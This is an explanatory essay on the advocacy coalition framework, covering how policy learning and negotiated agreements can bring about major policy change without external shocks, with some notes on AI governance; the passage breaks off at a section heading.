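# Major policy change without external shocks: learning and negotiated agreements in the advocacy coalition framework, and what they imply for AI governance

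## How does the advocacy coalition framework explain policy change?

The advocacy coalition framework is a theory of how rival groups of policy specialists make and change public policy, usually over a decade or more. Two American political scientists, Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith, created it in the 1980s. They were dissatisfied with the textbook picture of policy as a cycle of stages (a problem reaches the agenda, a legislature writes a law, an agency carries it out, somebody evaluates it), because it lists the stages without explaining what causes them. They also thought political scientists paid too little attention to scientific and technical information. Scholars in many countries have since applied, criticised and revised the framework, and *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (Jenkins-Smith and Weible, 2025) collects eleven recent case studies.

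For about twenty years, the framework's best-known claim was that a policy's basic direction will not change without an outside shock. Sabatier himself helped abandon that claim in 2007.

### Coalitions and their beliefs

The framework's unit of analysis is the policy subsystem, which consists of the people and organisations that regularly try to influence policy on one subject in one territory. In California water policy, these include the agencies that run the canals, the irrigation districts and cities that buy the water, environmental groups, fishing businesses, hydrologists and the journalists who cover the subject. Older American accounts concentrated on a closed triangle of legislative committee, interest group and agency. Weible and Nohrstedt, in their chapter *The advocacy coalition framework*, count anyone who tries to influence the subsystem as part of it. They add that subsystems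 nest and overlap, so a town's water subsystem is part of the state's and overlaps with its transport subsystem.

An advocacy coalition is a group of actors who share certain beliefs and coordinate their actions. Most subsystems have between one and five coalitions. A simplified account of California water policy has two. Farmers and southern cities see a water shortage and want more reservoirs and canals, while environmental and fishing groups see dying rivers and want more water left in them.

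Coalition members' beliefs come in three tiers. Deep core beliefs are general values and assumptions about people and government, such as how much nature matters apart from its use to humans, and they hardly ever change. Policy core beliefs are basic commitments that span the whole subsystem, such as whether water shortage or ecological damage is the more serious problem, and whether the state or local users should decide. These beliefs resist change and hold a coalition together. Secondary beliefs concern particular rules, instruments, places or budgets, such as how much water a pumping station may take in a dry spring. People revise these more easily.

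Self-interest can also motivate actors, such as an irrigation district that wants water for its members. The framework has always allowed for self-interest, but critics have long complained that studies using it neglect this motive. In *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy*, Pechmann and Hinkel (2026) respond by adding "material beliefs", so that they can analyse actors who pursue their own interest alongside those who pursue a broader social goal.

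Conflict distorts how coalitions see each other. People remember losses better than gains, so a farmer remembers the lawsuit that cut deliveries more vividly than the ones that failed. Over time, each side comes to see the other as more powerful and more malicious than it is. Sabatier and his co-authors named this the devil shift. It helps allies stick together because the other side looks dangerous, but it also makes compromise look like a trap.

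Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith treat a government programme as the winning coalition's beliefs put into practice, so policies have the same layers as beliefs. A major policy change alters a programme's policy core, meaning its basic direction. For example, it would be a major change if California stopped treating water policy as a matter of supply and gave rivers first claim on the flow, while a new limit at one pumping station would be minor. Real cases are often harder to classify. A change that overturns one district's policy may be a detail in the state's, and researchers who study beliefs regularly report trouble telling the policy core from the secondary tier.

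### Mature and new subsystems

The description so far fits a mature subsystem, with established coalitions and a record of past policy. *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) gives three signs of a new one. The issue, or a new way of framing it, has only just reached the political agenda; there is no policy on it yet, or only a first attempt; and nobody has settled which level of government should deal with it. A health crisis or a disruptive technology can create such a subsystem. Maturity is a matter of degree and does not depend on age alone.

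Ingold and her co-authors surveyed organisations in three Swiss cases: fracking in the canton of Neuchâtel (22 organisations), food waste (47) and antimicrobial resistance (37). They grouped the organisations first by policy core beliefs and then by secondary beliefs. The two groupings should be roughly the same if beliefs form a hierarchy, but they were not. For example, the four opponents of a fracking ban shared their policy core beliefs with twelve organisations that favoured restrictions. Organisations also did not work mainly with others that shared their beliefs. On antimicrobial resistance, the five organisations that opposed market-based instruments reported 24% of the possible ties to the majority, while members of the majority reported only 16% of the possible ties to one another. The study did not include a mature subsystem for comparison, and Ingold and her colleagues concede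 that mature subsystems don't always follow the pattern the framework predicts either.

New subsystems tend to harden into opposing coalitions. Garic and Leifeld (2025), in *A Three-Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems*, coded what organisations said in three British newspapers about the response to COVID-19 in March 2020 and that autumn. At first, most organisations belonged to one large network looking for any solution, while a few industries at its edge defended themselves. The network then split over which solutions worked best, and finally the resulting groups, including vested interests, formed two opposing coalitions. This took less than eight months, whereas earlier research had suggested it could take up to a decade. However, this was an emergency, and newspaper statements show what organisations say they believe, not whether they coordinate.

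A new subsystem may have no settled policy core to overturn and no organised opponent to learn from or bargain with. It is also unclear whether the first law on a subject counts as a "change" in the framework's sense. That law may set the policy direction that later reformers will have to oppose.

### Why change had to come from outside

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith started from the premise that nobody can weigh all the evidence on a subject like water, so people rely on their existing beliefs to decide which evidence to trust. The psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper demonstrated this effect in 1979 by giving supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed research on deterrence. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing and became more sure of that view. A new report on salmon numbers will therefore rarely win over an irrigation district,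 whose hydrologists will look for flaws in the sampling. If the evidence is too strong to dismiss, the district will revise a secondary belief, perhaps by accepting that the pumps should slow down in April, before it admits any weakness in its policy core.

Second, the dominant coalition usually controls the legal authority over its own programme. It does not want to use that authority against its policy core, and its opponents lack the means to do so. Learning can still improve the details, so minor change happens all the time. Major change requires a shift in the balance between the coalitions in legal authority, public support, information, money, leadership, or the number of people they can mobilise. A recession or a new governor might cause such a shift.

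The framework therefore includes two hypotheses about policy change, which Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith kept from the first version onwards. The first is that a significant disturbance from outside the subsystem is a necessary but not sufficient cause of change in a programme's policy core. Many shocks have no effect because nobody exploits them. The second is that the policy core will survive as long as the coalition that set up the programme stays in power in that jurisdiction, unless a higher jurisdiction imposes a change. In a study of Swedish nuclear policy, Nohrstedt (2005) accepted the first hypothesis as an important insight but argued that researchers still had to uncover how a disturbance turns into a new policy.

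The evidence that coalitions hold stubborn beliefs is mixed. According to Weible and Nohrstedt, studies of coalitions over time have found defections as well as stability. Even stubborn beliefs don't rule out major policy change without an external shock. They make a coalition unlikely to persuade itself to give up its policy core, but a disaster inside the subsystem can still discredit the people in charge, and two coalitions can reach a deal while they still disagree.

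### The revision of 2007

Sabatier and Weible (2007), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, filled both gaps. By then researchers had applied the framework beyond American environmental policy to many other countries, and in some of those a major change needs such broad consent that no coalition can expect to win outright. Sabatier and Weible added shocks from inside the subsystem, which can shift resources as outside shocks do and also suggest that the dominant coalition's policy has failed. From research on dispute resolution, they added negotiated agreements, which are settlements between opposing coalitions that change policy with the consent of both. They listed nine conditions for such an agreement. The most important for starting talks is a hurting stalemate, in which every side finds the status quo unacceptable and has no better venue in which to win.

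That makes four routes to major change. In California they might look like this:

- An external shock: a recession empties the state budget, and the coalition that wants new reservoirs loses the money for them.
- An internal shock: a dam fails after its operators put off repairs, and the public turns on the agencies that ran it.
- Policy-oriented learning, meaning a lasting change of belief or intention that comes from experience or new information: after years of monitoring, the farmers' coalition accepts that its canals are destroying the fishery.
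- A negotiated agreement: both coalitions are tired of lawsuits that neither can win, and they settle on a new division of the water.

Weible and Nohrstedt later turned the 2007 chapter's list into a hypothesis that one or more of the four routes is necessary, but not sufficient, for change in the policy core. This made the claim much harder to refute. A single major change without an external shock would have refuted the old version, but refuting the new one would take a major change with no external or internal shock, no learning and no negotiated agreement, and it is hard to imagine such a case. Weible and Nohrstedt left the second hypothesis unchanged. Read literally, it still rules out a dominant coalition staying in power and revising its own policy core, whether through learning or a negotiated agreement.

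Critics have noticed that the hypotheses rule out little. Dowding, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, calls the theory largely descriptive and most of its hypotheses relatively trivial, and he finds that even these have little empirical confirmation. Koebele, Nohrstedt and Weible, who work within the research programme, admit part of this in a paper on what precedes policy change, where they describe most of the existing work as single cases that confirm one or more of the four routes. Such cases show that each route occurs, but not how often it fails, because few researchers look for stalemates that produced no policy change.

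### What counts as a shock

An external shock comes from outside the subsystem's territory or subject, and people in the subsystem have little control over it. An internal shock happens inside the subsystem, where they could have done something about it, so blame is heavier afterward.

The framework counts a change of government as an external shock. Elections come every few years, so almost any major policy change will have followed one, and treating every election as a shock could leave no cases of change "without an external shock". The useful test is whether an election changed who held authority over the subject, and whether the new policy depended on that change.

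An AI accident would usually be an internal shock. If a system kills people through a fault that its developer could have fixed or a regulator could have caught, the event falls within the policy subject and the people to blame are members of the subsystem. The same is true of a warning shot, an AI incident short of catastrophe that is serious enough to show the danger to the public or to governments. An accident abroad may count as external. Nohrstedt treated the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, as external to Swedish nuclear policy, although both concerned nuclear power. This distinction is less clear for AI, since people in many countries use the same few companies' systems. Taken strictly, the original hypothesis implied that a domestic AI accident would not be enough for major policy change without some outside disturbance as well, and that a change of government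 might be enough without an accident.

Orders from a higher authority are not among the four routes. Congress or a federal court can force a new water policy on California whatever the state's coalitions think of it. Federal law could also override, or preempt, a state's AI law. Such an order does not fully explain the policy change, because the federal government's decision to act still needs explaining.

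Without shocks of either kind or orders from above, the remaining routes to change are learning and negotiated agreement. The revised hypothesis leaves open the empirical question of whether these two can produce major policy change, and whether they could do so for AI before any warning shot. It also allows routes to combine, and Weible and Nohrstedt ask when a series of shocks leads rivals to learn or negotiate. So a signed agreement in a case history doesn't show that change happened without a shock, because an election or accident a few years earlier may have led the parties to negotiate.

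## When do opposing coalitions learn from each other?

Weible and Nohrstedt count a better understanding of cause and effect, or of which strategies work, as policy-oriented learning, so a coalition can learn without being persuaded by its opponents. Suppose an irrigation district in California loses a lawsuit over fish, notices that the judge ignored its crop figures, and hires a biologist for the next case. The district has learned about strategy, but it is no closer to agreeing with the environmental groups that sued it.

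People learn more easily from allies than from opponents. Members of the same coalition start from similar assumptions, so they readily accept one another's findings, which mostly confirm what they already believed. Cross-coalition learning is harder to find. According to Weible and Nohrstedt, a 2009 review by Weible, Sabatier and McQueen found evidence that learning within coalitions reinforces beliefs, and mixed results on learning between them. Coalitions in a subsystem could therefore learn a lot while their beliefs move further apart.

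Other uses of research are also easy to mistake for learning. Weible (2008), in *Expert-Based Information and Policy Subsystems*, separates three uses. Officials use a study instrumentally when they have a problem, commission research on it and follow the findings. They use it politically when they want scientific authority for a decision they have already made, or evidence against an opponent. The third use is learning, in which research builds up "like sedimentation" and gradually changes what people believe, though a single report rarely does. So a farm lobby that cites an environmental group's report at a hearing may be using it politically, without having changed its beliefs.

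### The five hypotheses

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith proposed five hypotheses about when technical information leads opposing coalitions to learn from each other. The best known is that opponents are most likely to learn from each other when conflict is at an intermediate level and both sides have the technical resources to argue. If only the water districts can afford hydrologists, the fishing groups can't check the districts' model and have little reason to trust it.

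Learning also depends on what the coalitions disagree about. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected little learning when the coalitions' policy core beliefs conflict, for example over whether farms or rivers should come first. They expected more when at least one side can concede without giving up its core beliefs. The timing of spring pumping might be such a question if a fishing group thinks the river's survival depends on it and a farmer considers it a scheduling matter.

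Opposing coalitions are most likely to learn from each other at intermediate levels of conflict, because learning requires both attention to the other side's arguments and willingness to admit weak points in one's own. When conflict is low, the coalitions have more pressing business and rarely read each other's reports. They pay more attention as the threat grows. When conflict is very high, they still read the reports, but they do so to refute them, because admitting a weak point would help their opponents.

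Weible and Nohrstedt describe the expected relationship between conflict and learning as an inverted quadratic curve. As an illustration, let conflict, c, run from 0 to 1, and suppose that attention to opponents rises in proportion to c while willingness to concede a point falls as 1 − c. If learning needs both and varies with their product, c(1 − c), it is zero at either extreme and highest at c = ½, though the real peak could lie elsewhere. The hypothesis also includes no measure of conflict, so a researcher who has found learning in a dispute can always call the level of conflict "intermediate" afterwards.

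Learning between coalitions is also more likely in a forum that is prestigious enough to force experts from both sides to attend, provided that professional norms dominate the discussion. Experts attend because a boycott would leave their opponents to write the findings, and once there they have to defend their claims to people who can recognise a bad sample.

Learning also depends on the type of evidence. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected more learning about problems with accepted quantitative data and theory than about problems where the evidence is qualitative, subjective or missing. For example, two coalitions can check the same river gauge, but they will find it much harder to agree on what a wild river is worth, and each can fill the gap in the evidence with what it already believes.

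Because a problem's tractability depends on the theories and methods available, Weible shifts the focus of this hypothesis to whether the experts in a subsystem share them. An agricultural economist and a river ecologist may measure different parts of the same system and disagree about causes without either making a mistake. Coalitions will tend to listen to the discipline whose approach suits their beliefs, although Weible warns that training explains only part of how experts behave. If this is right, a problem that looks intractable may become more tractable once rival experts agree on what to measure.

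Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith also expected more learning about natural systems than about social or political ones. Natural systems don't respond strategically to regulators, as an irrigation district may once it knows how the state will judge it. Controlled experiments on natural systems are also more feasible. But most policy disputes involve both kinds of system. Biologists might agree on how much water salmon need while economists still disagree about what farmers would do with less of it.

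The remaining hypothesis is that technical information can affect policy, at least in the short run, by changing the views of policy brokers, even if it doesn't change those of the opposing coalition. Brokers are actors whose main concern is to keep conflict within limits and find a workable solution. The theory therefore depends less on anyone persuading a committed opponent.

Weible and Nohrstedt report that researchers have given the most attention to the hypotheses on conflict and forums, and the least to those on natural systems and brokers. They also say that learning needs more theoretical and practical work than any other part of the framework.

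### Experts in three kinds of subsystem

Weible brings several of these conditions together by describing three ideal types of subsystem.

| Type of subsystem | Relations between coalitions | Role of experts | Expected learning between coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitary | One coalition dominates and opponents are weak or absent | They agree with one another and support the dominant coalition from its edge | None |
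| Collaborative | Rivals still disagree but work together | They reconcile their methods and acknowledge uncertainty | High |
| Adversarial | Rivals compete for authority | They become leading allies of one side and targets for the other | Low |

Scientists' role changes with the level of conflict. Ingold (2018) observes that in a unitary subsystem with little conflict, politicians may ask scientists for advice and the scientists simply provide information. Where there is more conflict, scientists can act as advocates or brokers like anyone else. Weible suggests that one reason experts take sides is that people would otherwise largely ignore their work. Coalitions want experts because the public thinks of science as neutral, though each expert who joins a coalition presumably weakens that belief a little.

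The prediction that opposing coalitions learn more from each other in collaborative subsystems is unsurprising, because Weible defines these subsystems partly by intermediate conflict and cooperation across coalitions. A more useful question is how a subsystem becomes collaborative and whether it stays that way. Weible expects collaboration to break down when new actors arrive from a competing subsystem, or when an event upsets the balance of power. If learning takes many years, conflict has to stay moderate throughout.

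### Open, closed and professional forums

Jenkins-Smith's 1990 book *Democratic Politics and Policy Analysis* distinguishes forums by who may take part. An open forum, such as a public hearing or a newspaper debate, admits almost anyone. Participants have no common standard for judging a technical claim, and many are really addressing voters or their own members. A closed forum restricts entry, which may make agreement easier, but if its members have kept their opponents out, their agreement is little guide to whether those opponents would accept the evidence. In a professional forum, experts from rival coalitions can use their common analytical training and norms to examine one another's claims.

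Legislatures, agencies and courts are poor places for opposing coalitions to learn from each other. Weible notes that legislatures tend to avoid a conflict by writing vague laws, agencies respond with top-down orders, and courts resolve questions of procedure without settling the underlying dispute. A coalition can go through all three without having to answer its opponents' best technical argument.

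Sabatier and Zafonte (2001), in *Policy Knowledge*, an encyclopedia article, gave four rules for designing a professional forum:

- Composition: it should include scientists associated with each major coalition as well as neutral ones. The coalitions' own scientists can vouch for the result to their allies, and the neutral scientists help keep the discussion professional.
- Funding: the money should come from more than one coalition, because either side will distrust findings that the other side paid for.
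- Duration: the group should meet at least half a dozen times over a year or so. Scientists need time to go through the data, find one another's hidden assumptions and develop some trust.
- Context: the coalitions should face a stalemate that all of them find unacceptable. A coalition that is happy with current policy can lose by admitting that the evidence is against it, and it gains nothing from a consensus.

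The rule about stalemate makes it harder to separate learning from negotiated agreement, since a hurting stalemate is also the main condition for starting negotiations. A forum that meets the rule may produce both, and it can then be hard to tell whether the parties signed because the evidence persuaded them or because they were tired of fighting. The rule also implies that evidence alone will seldom get a coalition to negotiate if it is satisfied with the status quo.

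### Why would opponents join a forum?

Professional norms can only influence people who attend a forum. In *Policy forums*, Fischer and Leifeld (2015) give a more strategic account of why people attend. They define a policy forum as an organisation with a clear membership in which diverse actors, often including opponents, meet repeatedly about a policy issue. This excludes parliaments and single conferences. Joining is voluntary, so people join only if they expect the benefits to outweigh the time and other opportunities they give up.

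Members of a forum usually gain something from another member. Sometimes they all offer and want the same thing, as when fishers all agree to catch less so that the stock survives. Fischer and Leifeld think most forums involve unequal exchanges of different things. Scientists may contribute credibility and gain visibility, while a company contributes money and gains access to politicians. A forum becomes worthwhile when its members cannot get what they want by dealing in pairs. If A has something B wants, B has something C wants, and C has something A wants, no two of them can make a satisfactory trade alone.

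Fischer and Leifeld list eight goals that members of a forum may have. Three are learning, solving the problem, and building contacts and trust. Members may also want to push a position they already hold, lend legitimacy to a decision, improve their reputation, get an issue onto the agenda, or move a decision out of a venue where they expect to lose. Even the learning may be about what other members want, which helps with bargaining but need not change anyone's view of the problem. Founders can also set the agenda and choose the members. A government might found a forum to put scientists' names on a policy it has already chosen.

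This account helps to explain the hypothesis about prestigious forums. Experts may attend a prestigious panel because it is good for their careers or because staying away would look bad, and professional norms may then influence them anyway. Fischer and Leifeld build their theory from earlier literature and do not measure how often each motive prevails. But if they are right, attendance and joint reports are both weak evidence of learning. Better evidence would be a participant who later defends the new view among allies who dislike it.

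The strategic account also suggests that forums are fragile. Fischer and Leifeld argue that none will form when one side's gain is always another's loss, because members who lose on average over repeated meetings will leave. If the only practical result of agreeing on the salmon data were less water for the farmers, the farmers' experts would have good reason to keep disputing the data. A forum that also offered the farmers more predictable water deliveries would give them a reason to stay, but its members would then be bargaining as well as studying the salmon.

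How much members of a forum will admit depends partly on whether its discussions are public. Fischer and Leifeld note that openness makes a forum more legitimate and can make speakers treat opponents with more respect. It can also prevent learning, because voters may punish a politician for changing position, and interest group leaders have to look loyal to their members. In private, they can concede a point or admit that a problem is complicated without losing face, but outsiders then have less reason to trust the result, and lobbyists can influence it more easily. Sabatier and Zafonte's rules on membership and money might reduce that distrust without requiring every discussion to be public, but they would not remove it.

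Decision rules involve a similar trade-off. Requiring unanimity stops powerful members from imposing their will, but when conflict is high it also lets one extreme member block everything. If the forum's conclusions aren't binding, members risk less by joining but may also put less work into it. Having several forums on the same subject weakens all of them, since a coalition that dislikes how one discussion is going can look for a more favorable one. Fischer and Leifeld don't recommend a single best design, because that depends on what the members want from the forum.

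### How learning becomes policy

Learning changes a law only if somebody with legal authority acts on it, and Weible and Nohrstedt concede that the framework has little theory of how this happens. They mention two sequences that begin with the coalitions, and the hypothesis about brokers adds a third.

The shortest path from learning to policy change begins with a dominant coalition. In the California example, monitoring shows year after year that fish numbers fall when the pumps run hardest. The farmers' coalition first blames the sampling, but then its own hydrologists repeat the work and get the same result. Its leaders eventually accept that the canals are doing the damage, and they use their influence over the water agency to change the programme. This can happen without their opponents changing their minds. But this path is hard to start, because a dominant coalition has the least need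 to listen to bad news.

When neither coalition dominates, both may have to change their positions. Their experts might agree on how much water the fish need in a dry April, while the farmers accept a limit on pumping and the environmental groups accept a looser one in wet years. The coalitions can then support the same rule before the legislature or the agency, even if they still disagree about what rivers are for.

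Policy can also change through a broker. Brokers can belong to any kind of organisation, so a researcher has to identify them by what they do. A broker might be a senior official in the water agency or a scientist whom both sides respect. Weible and Nohrstedt write that brokers may learn before the coalitions do and then help them learn from each other. If the broker also has the power to decide, policy can change sooner. But a coalition that the broker overrules remains unpersuaded, and it may challenge the decision in court or wait for a friendlier official.

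Information can also shift power without persuading any opponent. Weible gives the example of American nuclear power, where scientists helped create the industry's good reputation after the Second World War. In the 1960s, scientists leaked safety concerns that eventually changed how people saw the industry and led to major changes in the 1970s. Outsiders who take up such information can give the weaker coalition new support. The stronger coalition then loses power without having learned anything, so such a case is evidence that expertise can matter politically but provides little evidence about cross-coalition learning.

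### Can learning produce major change by itself?

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith advised researchers to follow a subsystem for ten years or more, partly to observe learning. That is a long time in a field that changes as fast as AI. They also expected learning to affect mostly secondary beliefs, which would ordinarily lead to minor policy change. Some studies have found that learning also affects policy core beliefs. Larsen and colleagues (2006), cited by Weible and Nohrstedt, found learning across coalitions in Danish pharmacy policy in both policy core and secondary beliefs.

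The theory leaves some room for such results. It expects secondary beliefs to change first, but core beliefs could still change later. A farmers' coalition could accept one limit on pumping after another until "supply comes first" no longer described the policy it was defending, and its members might eventually recognize this. The coalition could also concede something it considers secondary but its opponents consider fundamental. Policy might then change substantially without any change in the farmers' core beliefs, although researchers could reasonably disagree about whether to call the policy change major.

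Brokers can bring about major change more quickly, but probably in fewer cases. A broker who wants to change the basic direction of policy will usually need the consent of any dominant coalition. Brokers therefore seem most likely to succeed where no coalition dominates, often by arranging a negotiated agreement.

On the theory alone, learning looks better at preparing major change than at completing it. It can give the coalitions agreed facts and a proposal that is ready when a stalemate or a shock makes them willing to act. Major change through learning alone remains possible but would be hard to recognise. Ten years usually include several elections and perhaps a recession, and many of a coalition's members will have left by the end. The coalition's average opinion can shift as younger members replace those who retire, even if nobody has changed their mind. To separate this from learning,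 researchers need to ask the same people about their beliefs more than once, preferably starting before any shock.

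## How much do opponents' beliefs change in practice?

In some collaborative forums, more than half of the participants report that taking part changed their minds about something. Leach, Weible and colleagues (2014), in *Fostering Learning through Collaboration*, surveyed 121 participants in ten American partnerships on marine aquaculture, the farming of fish and shellfish in the sea. They found two kinds of learning, new knowledge and changed beliefs, in 56% to 87% of participants. People who had gained knowledge were also more likely to change an opinion on science or policy, which is evidence against the idea that new information mostly reinforces existing beliefs.

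A "changed belief" in this research can be quite small, though. Vince (2010), one of the co-authors, had already analysed nine partnerships from the same project in a thesis. The survey asked whether the partnership had at least partly led respondents to change their professional opinion on any scientific or technical issue, or their opinion on any significant policy issue. Of the 110 who answered, 61 (55%) said yes to at least one question. Someone who had revised a view on fish feed counted the same as someone who had dropped their opposition to fish farms. The questions also didn't cover who had persuaded respondents or in which direction, so a person who had moved further away from an opponent would count too.

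Several partnerships included no environmental groups, which Vince treated as the industry's critics, so some respondents had no opponents present. In those partnerships, 53% of respondents reported a changed belief, compared with 57% where environmental groups took part, and the difference was not statistically significant. If respondents were learning mainly from opponents, the gap should be larger. Many of them probably learned from colleagues with whom they didn't deeply disagree.

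### Changes in policy core beliefs

Interviews give a better idea of which beliefs change. Lange (2016), in *Policy-Oriented Learning Among National Forest Stakeholders in the Pacific Northwest*, interviewed 20 people who had worked on the region's forest policy since at least the late 1980s, when the timber industry and conservationists were fighting over old-growth trees. Sixteen had revised at least one policy belief since the federal government adopted its Northwest Forest Plan in 1994. Lange's percentages imply that fourteen people revised a secondary belief and seven a policy core belief, with five doing both. So secondary beliefs changed more easily, as the framework expects, but about a third of the sample had revised a policy core belief. However, the interviewees had to recall their beliefs from twenty years earlier, and the sample leaves out anyone who had given up and left.

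Scientific information was not a major influence on the stakeholders. Most credited conflict resolution, experience of how the policy worked in practice, or their observations of environmental and social conditions. This is surprising, because they had plenty of research available, and a team of scientists had developed the plan, which included a scheme for testing its assumptions.

Larsen, Vrangbæk and Traulsen (2006), in *Advocacy coalitions and pharmacy policy in Denmark*, found a shift in policy core beliefs across a whole subsystem. They used documents and interviews to follow Danish policy on the sale of medicines from 1996 to 2001. One coalition wanted the state to control pharmacies and the other wanted full liberalisation. During this period, the people involved generally became less favourable to market reform. They give two reasons for the shift. As the discussion became more specific,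 technical matters began to influence the participants, which is close to what Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith meant by learning. Established norms also led politicians to take account of the pharmacists' concerns. That could be learning too, but it could equally be the influence of a well-connected profession.

Such shifts may be unusual. Gronow, Satoh and Ylä-Anttila write in *The conditions for policy-oriented learning*, an analysis of Finnish climate policy, that many researchers have concluded that actors seldom change their beliefs and that polarisation is more common than convergence. The high rates in the aquaculture partnerships don't contradict this, because someone can revise several opinions in a forum without changing their position on the main dispute.

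### Which conditions helped?

Weible, Sabatier and McQueen (2009), in *Themes and Variations*, reviewed 80 applications of the framework from nearly twenty years. Researchers had tended to confirm the framework's hypotheses overall, but the conditions for learning between coalitions remained an open question. Weible and Nohrstedt describe the review's results on professional forums as mixed. Koebele (2017), in *Linking Policy-Oriented Learning to Policy Change in Collaborative Environmental Governance Processes*, still called the evidence mixed, citing a 2014 restatement of the framework by Jenkins-Smith and others.

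Nedergaard (2009), in *Policy Learning Processes in International Committees*, surveyed the members of nearly a hundred committees of the Nordic Council of Ministers, through which the Nordic governments cooperate. He got 398 replies from 754 eligible people. He measured learning by whether a committee reached consensus after disagreeing and whether individuals had changed their recommendations or their attitude to technical solutions. He tested ten hypotheses, most of them derived from the framework, and confirmed none as originally stated. He rejected some and revised most of the others to fit the results.

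Nedergaard rejected the hypothesis about conflict because committees learned more when they did not split into coalitions. But he had tested a simplified version, that learning is more likely when two coalitions with different views confront each other. His result is compatible with the original hypothesis, which predicts the most learning at an intermediate level of conflict. His respondents were also mainly civil servants from friendly countries who met to compare experience, so they poorly represent irrigation districts and fishing groups.

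Vince also examined conflict, which he measured by how much the members of each partnership differed on general questions about people and nature. In his first models, partnerships with more disagreement showed less learning, but nine partnerships were too few to separate the effect of conflict from the effects of other differences between them, and he dropped the variable. Even with it, his models could have detected only a steady rise or fall. The evidence on conflict therefore remains mixed, and neither survey tested the predicted curve.

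The claim that well-run forums promote learning has better support. Nedergaard found more individual learning in prestigious committees, and more consensus in committees where professional norms dominated. In the aquaculture survey, Vince combined ratings of whether the process was fair, whether discussion was civil, and whether a respected person mediated conflicts. Each additional point on this five-point scale multiplied the odds of a changed belief by 3.3. Leach and colleagues found that people gained more knowledge where they considered the procedure fair and the other participants trustworthy. These findings are consistent with Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's emphasis on professional norms, although fairness and trust are not quite the norms they had in mind.

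Trust did not always lead to changed beliefs. Members of a Florida working group on net-pen fish farming trusted one another more than members of almost any other partnership did, yet only 30% of them reported a changed belief, the lowest rate among the nine partnerships. They also felt little need for one another. Vince asked members of all the partnerships whether it was essential to find solutions that satisfied every member, and whether a breakdown would delay progress for years. Each additional point of agreement multiplied the odds of a changed belief by 2.7. He calls this a measure of hurting stalemate, but it is closer to a measure of mutual dependence, because neither question covers whether people found the status quo unacceptable. Nearly half the members of a committee on shellfish farming in Washington State reported a changed belief, even though the committee had the lowest scores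 for trust, facilitation and mutual dependence.

The results on the type of evidence partly contradict the framework. In support of it, Vince cites a 2005 study by Meijerink, who attributed the deadlock over Dutch coastal flooding around 1970 partly to a lack of shared knowledge about coastal ecology. But Leach and his co-authors found that participants gained more knowledge when the science was uncertain, and also when they had less technical competence. Perhaps people have more to learn in those conditions. Koebele suggests another explanation, that settled science leaves opponents less to deliberate about. Nedergaard found that empirical data helped whether or not they were quantitative, and helped most when they came from a source close to the committee.

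The hypothesis that natural systems are easier to learn about than social ones has hardly been tested. Most of these studies concern fish, water or forests, and none compares a natural problem with a social one under similar conditions. Core beliefs did shift on Danish pharmacy policy, which is a social problem, but one case is not enough to test the hypothesis. The hypothesis that new information can change policy by persuading brokers has also hardly been tested. Nedergaard found that a neutral chair who could persuade with authority helped committees reach consensus, but he did not measure whether evidence had changed the chair's views or whether policy changed as a result.

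### Learning in Colorado's water negotiations

Colorado set up a collaborative process on water in 2005, three years after a catastrophic drought. Nine regional roundtables and a statewide committee brought together farmers, cities, environmental groups and others. More than 300 people eventually took part. In 2013 the governor ordered the state's first water plan, and the roundtables supplied much of its content. The state finished the plan in November 2015.

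Koebele used this case to ask whether the framework needs adjusting for collaborative settings. *Using the Advocacy Coalition Framework to Understand Collaborative Policy Processes* (Koebele, 2016) draws on 28 interviews and argues that coalitions may be less stable than the framework assumes when rules push their members towards consensus. Coalitions still matter, because the process depends on how they adjust to one another. *Integrating collaborative governance theory with the Advocacy Coalition Framework* (Koebele, 2018) develops three propositions from this work, about coalition behaviour, learning and policy change. If consensus rules can make opponents work together, cooperation alone is weak evidence that their beliefs have converged.

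For her 2017 test, Koebele added twelve interviews and a survey, which 111 of 341 members answered. She hypothesized that each of three features would help opponents learn: a requirement for consensus, repeated face-to-face meetings with strong leaders, and open deliberation on diverse information. Her fourth hypothesis was that more learning leads to more policy change. She could not test the first three separately because respondents who reported one feature usually reported the others. A single score combining the features predicted learning, but leadership added nothing by itself. Strong leadership was associated with more learning among people who already liked collaboration, and with slightly less among those who didn't. Koebele suggests that reluctant participants may resent a leader who pushes them to cooperate.

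She measured learning with five statements about whether respondents better understood Colorado's water, its water law, other people's values and what was politically feasible, and whether they felt better prepared for future collaboration. None of the statements was about a change in belief. A farmer could agree with all five and still oppose the environmental groups as firmly as before, while knowing better how to defeat them. One interviewee described the change on both sides as "a slight increase in the degree of realism and practicality".

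### Did they learn, or only say so?

Surveys like these can't reliably distinguish learning from a strategic change in stated beliefs. A fish-farming company that realises it will lose a fight over waste might start saying that it has come to share its neighbours' concerns. Its representative would probably give the same survey answers as someone who had been persuaded. Nedergaard admits that strategic answers are hard to avoid, and he promised respondents anonymity to discourage such answers. Anonymity reduces pressure from colleagues, but respondents may still want to think of themselves as open-minded.

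Koebele warns that people may agree with statements about consensus and learning because agreement seems like the right answer. Most of the responses to these statements in her survey were clustered at the positive end. The invitations also came from the state water board that was running the process, which would not have encouraged frank criticism. Self-reports could also understate learning, since advocates may not notice a gradual change of mind or may not want to admit to one.

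Another problem is that Nedergaard's measure for whole committees counts consensus as learning, so it would also count a deal between delegations that had not changed their beliefs. He also asked whether committees had reached agreement on basic social values, and 105 people answered "don't know" or "not relevant". That suggests many of them had never discussed those values in their committee.

Gronow and colleagues use repeated surveys, so they don't rely on people remembering their earlier opinions. They survey the main organisations in Finnish climate policy twice, check whether pairs of organisations have moved closer in their beliefs, and separate communication within a coalition from communication between coalitions. Experiments with AI forecasters also record opinions before and after debate. People can still answer repeated surveys strategically, and an organisation's answers may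 change because a different person fills in the form. But repeated surveys can show whether opponents moved towards each other, which the aquaculture questions could not.

### Were the participants already moderate?

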